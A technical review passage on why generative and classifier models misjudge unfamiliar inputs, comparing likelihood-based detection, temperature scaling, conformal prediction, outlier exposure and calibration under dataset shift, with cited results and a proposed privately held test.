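Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, such as medical and financial records. Ranking inputs by the flow's likelihood gave an average AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of 13 other methods. The AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where eight of the other methods also did worse than guessing. Kim, Phee and Yoon chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on the same datasets, so the absolute figures are somewhat inflated.

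They attribute the difference partly to the number of dimensions. When the familiar data have higher entropy, the advantage of simpler data can add up over thousands of pixels, as in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.9, but most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns.

To test this, Kim and colleagues split images into nearly independent components and trained flows on different numbers of them.

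| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, 1,024 components | AUROC, 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

Using fewer components weakened the reversal but never removed it, and it made detection worse where likelihood had worked well. This fits the entropy argument. However, dropping components also discards detail, so local detail could still be responsible.

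Their other explanation is that table columns are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. They estimated that the intrinsic dimension of four image collections was at most 2% of the number of pixel values, while that of four of the tables was 39% to 81% of the number of columns. Weaker relations between columns would give a flow fewer local patterns to use. The tabular results therefore don't show whether a perfect model would still rate unfamiliar inputs too highly.

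### How both sides can be right

The entropy identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem shows where the two arguments meet. For a perfect model of familiar data p, unfamiliar data q have the higher average log-density if

H(p) − H(q) > KL(q ‖ p)

Zhang and colleagues argue that if q contains images that p can never produce, the divergence is infinite and a perfect model does not rate images from q above those from p on average. If p can produce everything in q, the divergence can be smaller than the difference in entropy, and in that case even a perfect model rates images from q higher on average.

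Le Lan and Dinh reply, correctly, that the slightest Gaussian noise makes any two image sources overlap, but the overlap can be far too small to matter. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every possible photograph differs from a given image of a house number by at least 0.1 per pixel value (root mean square). The log density at the house number is then at least 153,600 nats below the peak of the noise around a single photograph. Noisy photographs average at most about 18,600 nats below that peak, even if the source could produce every combination of the 256 brightness levels.

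Occasional stray images would matter much more. Suppose one in a million images from CIFAR-10's source is a house number. The true density of house numbers is then at least a millionth of their density under their own source, which adds at most 20 bits per image, or less than 0.01 bits per dimension. Glow scores house numbers at 2.06 bits per dimension when trained on them, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10's source would score them at about 2.07 or lower. To rate photographs as more likely than house numbers, it would have to score photographs below that, about 40% less than Glow's 3.46.

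A perfect model's rating of house numbers can depend on whether they never occur or occur once in a million images, and 50,000 training photographs are too few to tell which. But a model trained without house numbers cannot have learned how rare they are. Its density for them comes from how its architecture extrapolates, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Correcting that error would still not guarantee good detection if the sources of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

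The two sides also agree that a detector needs some assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that practically any score, even one based on the exact density, does no better than guessing at detecting inputs from at least one unfamiliar source.

### Testing with a known density

Researchers could separate the two effects by using an artificial image source whose exact density they can calculate. Zhang and colleagues used a trained Glow model as the source and fitted a second Glow to 40,000 of its samples. The exact density separated those samples from photographs of faces with an AUROC of 0.96. The second model fitted the samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the source, but its AUROC was 0.98. The experiment can't explain the reversal, because it used faces instead of house numbers and no reversal occurred.

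Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow on clothing images, and it rated MNIST digits above its own samples. If we treat that flow as the source of the data, its density is exact, so a perfect model of that source would also rate the digits higher. But a flow gives every image some density, so using one as the source assumes the overlap that Zhang and colleagues dispute. The source would also include any errors from the flow's training on real clothing.

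A cleaner source would be a program that draws textured images by fixed random rules and can calculate the exact probability of any image. Researchers could add a simpler kind of image at a chosen rate, such as zero, one in a million or one in a thousand, and train the same models at each rate. At a rate of zero, any probability a model gives the simple images is an estimation error, and training on larger datasets would show whether that error shrinks. At the other rates, the exact probabilities would show whether the rare simple images rank above the common textured ones even without estimation error. If the models rated the simple images equally highly at all three rates, their scores would reflect the architecture rather than how often such images occur.

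## Do the remedies hold on inputs unlike those they were tuned on?

A remedy has to work on inputs that its developers did not have when they chose its settings, whether the fault lies in the models or in how people interpret their densities. Developers usually fit a correction to held-out examples from the same source as the training data, then test it on more examples from that source. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) notes that calibration depends on both the classifier and the distribution, so a classifier can be well calibrated on its training distribution and badly calibrated on another. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, because a damaged photograph still has a correct label to check the confidence against.

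### Why one temperature is not enough

In the earlier example of a classifier far from its training data, the gap between two class scores grew by 0.5 per unit of distance. The table shows the classifier's confidence with no correction, with a temperature of 3, and with a temperature that grows with distance.

| Distance | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 0.3 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
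| 20 | 99.995% | 96.6% | 84.1% |
| 30 | 99.99997% | 99.3% | 84.1% |

A fixed temperature only delays the rise. To keep confidence constant, the temperature has to grow in proportion to the distance.

A single temperature can fail even if the gap does not grow. Suppose the gap is always 4, and the classifier is right on 90% of clear photographs and 70% of blurred ones. The best temperature is about 1.8 for the clear photographs and 4.7 for the blurred ones. At 1.8 the classifier is 90% confident on both kinds, which is 20 points too high for the blurred photographs, and at 4.7 it is 70% confident on both, which is 20 points too low for the clear ones. Raising the temperature from 1.8 towards 4.7 reduces the first error but increases the second.

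### How corrections fared on damaged images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of this kind. They trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives quartiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) over the damaged test sets. An upper quartile of 0.288 means that the ECE was above 0.288 on a quarter of these sets. Each ensemble contains ten networks.

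| Method | CIFAR-10, lower | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper | ImageNet, lower | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

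Temperature scaling reduced the lower quartile on ImageNet by 46% but the upper quartile by only 21%. Ensembles reduced the upper quartile by 68%, probably because their networks disagree more on badly damaged images. Five networks were enough to get most of this benefit.

The results were less favourable on other kinds of data. In a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. An ensemble raised it to 0.100, and dropout lowered it to 0.085. They also tested the methods on a mix of known and unknown classes from Ren and colleagues' bacterial DNA data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

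### Temperatures that depend on the input

A natural response is to raise the temperature for unfamiliar inputs. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, compute a separate temperature for each input x:

S(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

Here s_l is the distance from x to its k-th nearest training example, measured using the features in layer l of the classifier. For CIFAR-10, k is 50. The weights w₁ to w_L must be positive, so the temperature can only rise with distance. Tomani and colleagues fit the weights only to clean, familiar held-out images. The table gives the ECE in per cent, averaged over clean images and five strengths of damage.

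| Data and network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Distance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 23.83 | 8.80 | 8.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.49 | 8.81 | 8.79 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |

The distance helped some networks greatly and others hardly at all. For the vision transformer, it only undid the harm from the single temperature.

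The method may also fail far from the data. Tomani and colleagues normalise the features before measuring distances. If this means scaling each feature vector to length 1, as is usual, no distance can exceed 2, so the temperature has a maximum. A ReLU network's class scores can grow without bound, so its confidence would still tend to 1 far enough along a ray.

Other methods use different signals. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) sets the temperature from the gap between logits, and reports lower calibration error than a single temperature on sketches and damaged photographs. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the rank of an input's confidence instead, which changes less if a shift rescales all the logits. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses a normalizing flow, a type of generative model, to estimate the density of a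 3D object detector's internal features, and adjusts both the class probabilities and the variances of the predicted positions based on that density.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested several corrections on shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital, scanner or laboratory stain. The distance method of Tomani and colleagues substantially improved calibration on mammograms, worsened it on tissue slides when combined with some corrections, and made little difference on several other tasks. Tests on artificially damaged images had evidently not fully predicted how the method would perform on real shifts.

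### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, whatever model is used. To get a rate of 90%, a developer might take 99 held-out examples and compute an error score for each, such as one minus the probability the model assigns to the right label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

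If the new example is drawn independently from the same source, the score of its right label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it ranks in the first 90 and the set contains the right label. This guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the model, so it holds even for a badly overconfident one. But the guarantee is an average over inputs, so the misses can all fall on the most extreme ones.

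A shift in the data breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. For example, if Gaussian errors double in size on new data, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contain only about 59%, the same as for the earlier forecast with half the spread it needed. The result is even worse far from the training data, where a ReLU classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class. The prediction set then contains only that class, so the answer looks as certain as possible.

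Weighting the held-out examples can restore the guarantee in some cases. An example counts for more if inputs like it are more common in the new data than in the old. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for correcting a change in the inputs this way: the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the new inputs must fall where the old source also produces inputs. A house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles breaks the second condition. The weight is also the same ratio of new density to old density that an ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs would use, so it is just as hard to estimate.

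### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar examples to the training itself. For a classifier with K classes, the loss becomes

E_familiar[−log p(y|x)] + α · E_outlier[−(1/K) · Σ_k log p(k|x)]

The first term is the usual loss for the right label y. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K. With ten classes its minimum is 2.30, and it rises to 6.12 if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally. The constant α sets how much the outliers count.

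In a generative model, the extra term instead lowers the likelihood of the outliers, as in the experiments of Kirichenko et al., Schirrmeister et al. and Zhang et al. The success of these experiments is weak evidence that the method works on new kinds of input, because the outliers used in training were either the test data themselves or closely related to them.

Li and colleagues examined the side effects in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs from other categories as outliers. Detection improved for most kinds of unfamiliar image but not for MNIST digits, which look unlike the outliers. Accuracy fell on familiar images, and by more than 10% on three datasets that show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10 in different or artificially damaged photographs. Training for uncertainty on a wide range of images apparently made the network less able to recognise familiar objects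 in unfamiliar pictures. The study tested only one architecture and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ with others.

Another approach adds an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. The extra class helped only with inputs similar to the outliers used in training.

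Outliers used only to choose a temperature need not resemble the test data. Roschewitz and colleagues left the trained classifier unchanged and added photographs of textures to the held-out set, about one for every ten familiar images. The same textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including mammograms and chest X-rays. Plain temperature scaling with these outliers did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. A classifier that is overconfident on most shifted data benefits from almost anything that raises its temperature, whereas recognising an unfamiliar object requires features that distinguish it.

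This remedy shares the drawback of any single temperature, and it sometimes made calibration on familiar images substantially worse. In ensembles, using the textures often worsened calibration on both shifted and familiar data. Averaging already lowers an ensemble's confidence, so lowering it further may make the ensemble underconfident. Correcting each network with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging gave the best results under shift.

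### Larger models and more training data

Larger models may not make these corrections unnecessary. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer vision models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 versus 0.038).

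The newer models became better calibrated on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs gathered by the same procedure. Their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Shifts in the data generally raise confidence relative to accuracy. The newer models were underconfident to begin with, so part of their improvement came from this increase offsetting their initial error.

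Correcting a model's underconfidence on familiar images can worsen its calibration on damaged ones. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But for an underconfident model, the fitted temperature raises confidence, which is the wrong direction for damaged images. At the two highest strengths of damage, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

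The advantage also depended on the subject of the images. Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older networks on about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions, and the calibration error of all four again rose with image damage. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on vast amounts of similar data rather than to the architecture. Two other studies also suggest that the number of parameters matters less than pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks pretrained on broad collections of images were better calibrated under shift, and attributed the gain to the pretraining rather than the size. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement on moderately or severely damaged images.

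Averaging over models can become less effective with more familiar data, because the posterior over a network's parameters narrows and the models in it disagree less. In the earlier example, averaging over last layers limited confidence far from the data to 83.1%. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard deviation of the score gap, raising the limit to about 96%. Li and colleagues observed this effect in a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, its detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a single network.

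Li and colleagues also measured how much information large models retain about unfamiliar objects. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on its features to separate ImageNet photographs from photographs in other categories. This classifier should do better than any detector trained only on familiar data, because it trains on both kinds. The largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet, still left an error (one minus the AUROC) of more than 5%. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better. But all six practical detectors they tested did worse than the linear classifier, and the error fell only slowly as models grew.

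### Errors that averages conceal

A model can also look well calibrated on familiar data because its underconfidence on some questions cancels its overconfidence on others. Suppose a language model gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of law questions. On an equal mix, its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero. If only the mix changes, so that four-fifths of the questions are about law, its accuracy falls to 58% and it is overconfident by 12 points.

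Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for such groups without naming them in advance. They define the local error at an input x as

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

where f is the model's confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A negative δ means overconfidence. One answer reveals little about δ, so they average Y − f over similar inputs. They train a network to arrange the inputs so that these local averages are as far from zero as possible, with a penalty that stops it from isolating single examples and fitting their noise.

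Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied the method to 12 open language models, before instruction tuning, on four benchmarks. They compared the overall calibration error with the error in the group where the model was overconfident or the one where it was underconfident, whichever was worse. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the worse group's error was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that group contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, the local errors varied more in the larger models. They suggest that abilities may improve unevenly across subjects as models grow, which would leave some subjects badly calibrated.

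Temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often worsened it for answers that were already well calibrated. A correction based on the estimated δ reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident groups. The tests used held-out questions from the same benchmarks, so they do not show whether the correction would work on a new subject.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, found a related problem in image classifiers trained until they made no training errors. Confidence stayed close to 100% around each training image, out to 20% or 30% of the distance to the nearest image of another class, even when the training labels were random. If two classes overlap, such a network is as confident in the overlap as it is where the label is clear, and a single temperature cannot lower its confidence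 only in the overlap. They proved that for many overlapping distributions, even the ideal temperature leaves such a network asymptotically no better calibrated than random guessing. Training on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels avoids the problem.

### Testing on data the designers have not seen

Many of these tests reuse data that influenced the methods. Researchers have compared corrections on the same public sets of corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs for years, and the methods that did best there had no consistent advantage on the real shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues studied. ImageNet-A, a common test of severe shift, consists of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. Some large models have also trained on the images that were meant to be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that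 out-of-distribution detection improved abruptly in models whose pretraining data included the test categories, although accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

Li and colleagues selected the features that best separated ImageNet photographs from one unfamiliar collection, which raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But in a small vision transformer, the features chosen for one collection made detection worse on two others.

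A decisive test would use unfamiliar data that was not used to design, train or tune the methods. An independent group could collect several kinds of data and keep them private, while developers submitted complete systems with every temperature, weight and threshold fixed. Some of the data should show familiar objects in new conditions, so that the group can measure both calibration and accuracy and detect the losses that outlier exposure can cause. Other data should contain new objects, some simpler and some more complex than the training images, because likelihood corrections have often worked for only one of the two. Forecasting models would need to be tested on extreme events kept private in the same way, with separate checks on whether the models' prediction intervals contain those events.

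The group should report results separately for each kind of data, because errors in opposite directions could again cancel out in an average. If a correction fitted only to familiar data did well on every kind, the familiar data would evidently contain enough information to set it. If only methods trained on similar outliers succeeded, developers would have to anticipate the inputs they need protection from. In either case, the test would show success only on the kinds of data it included.
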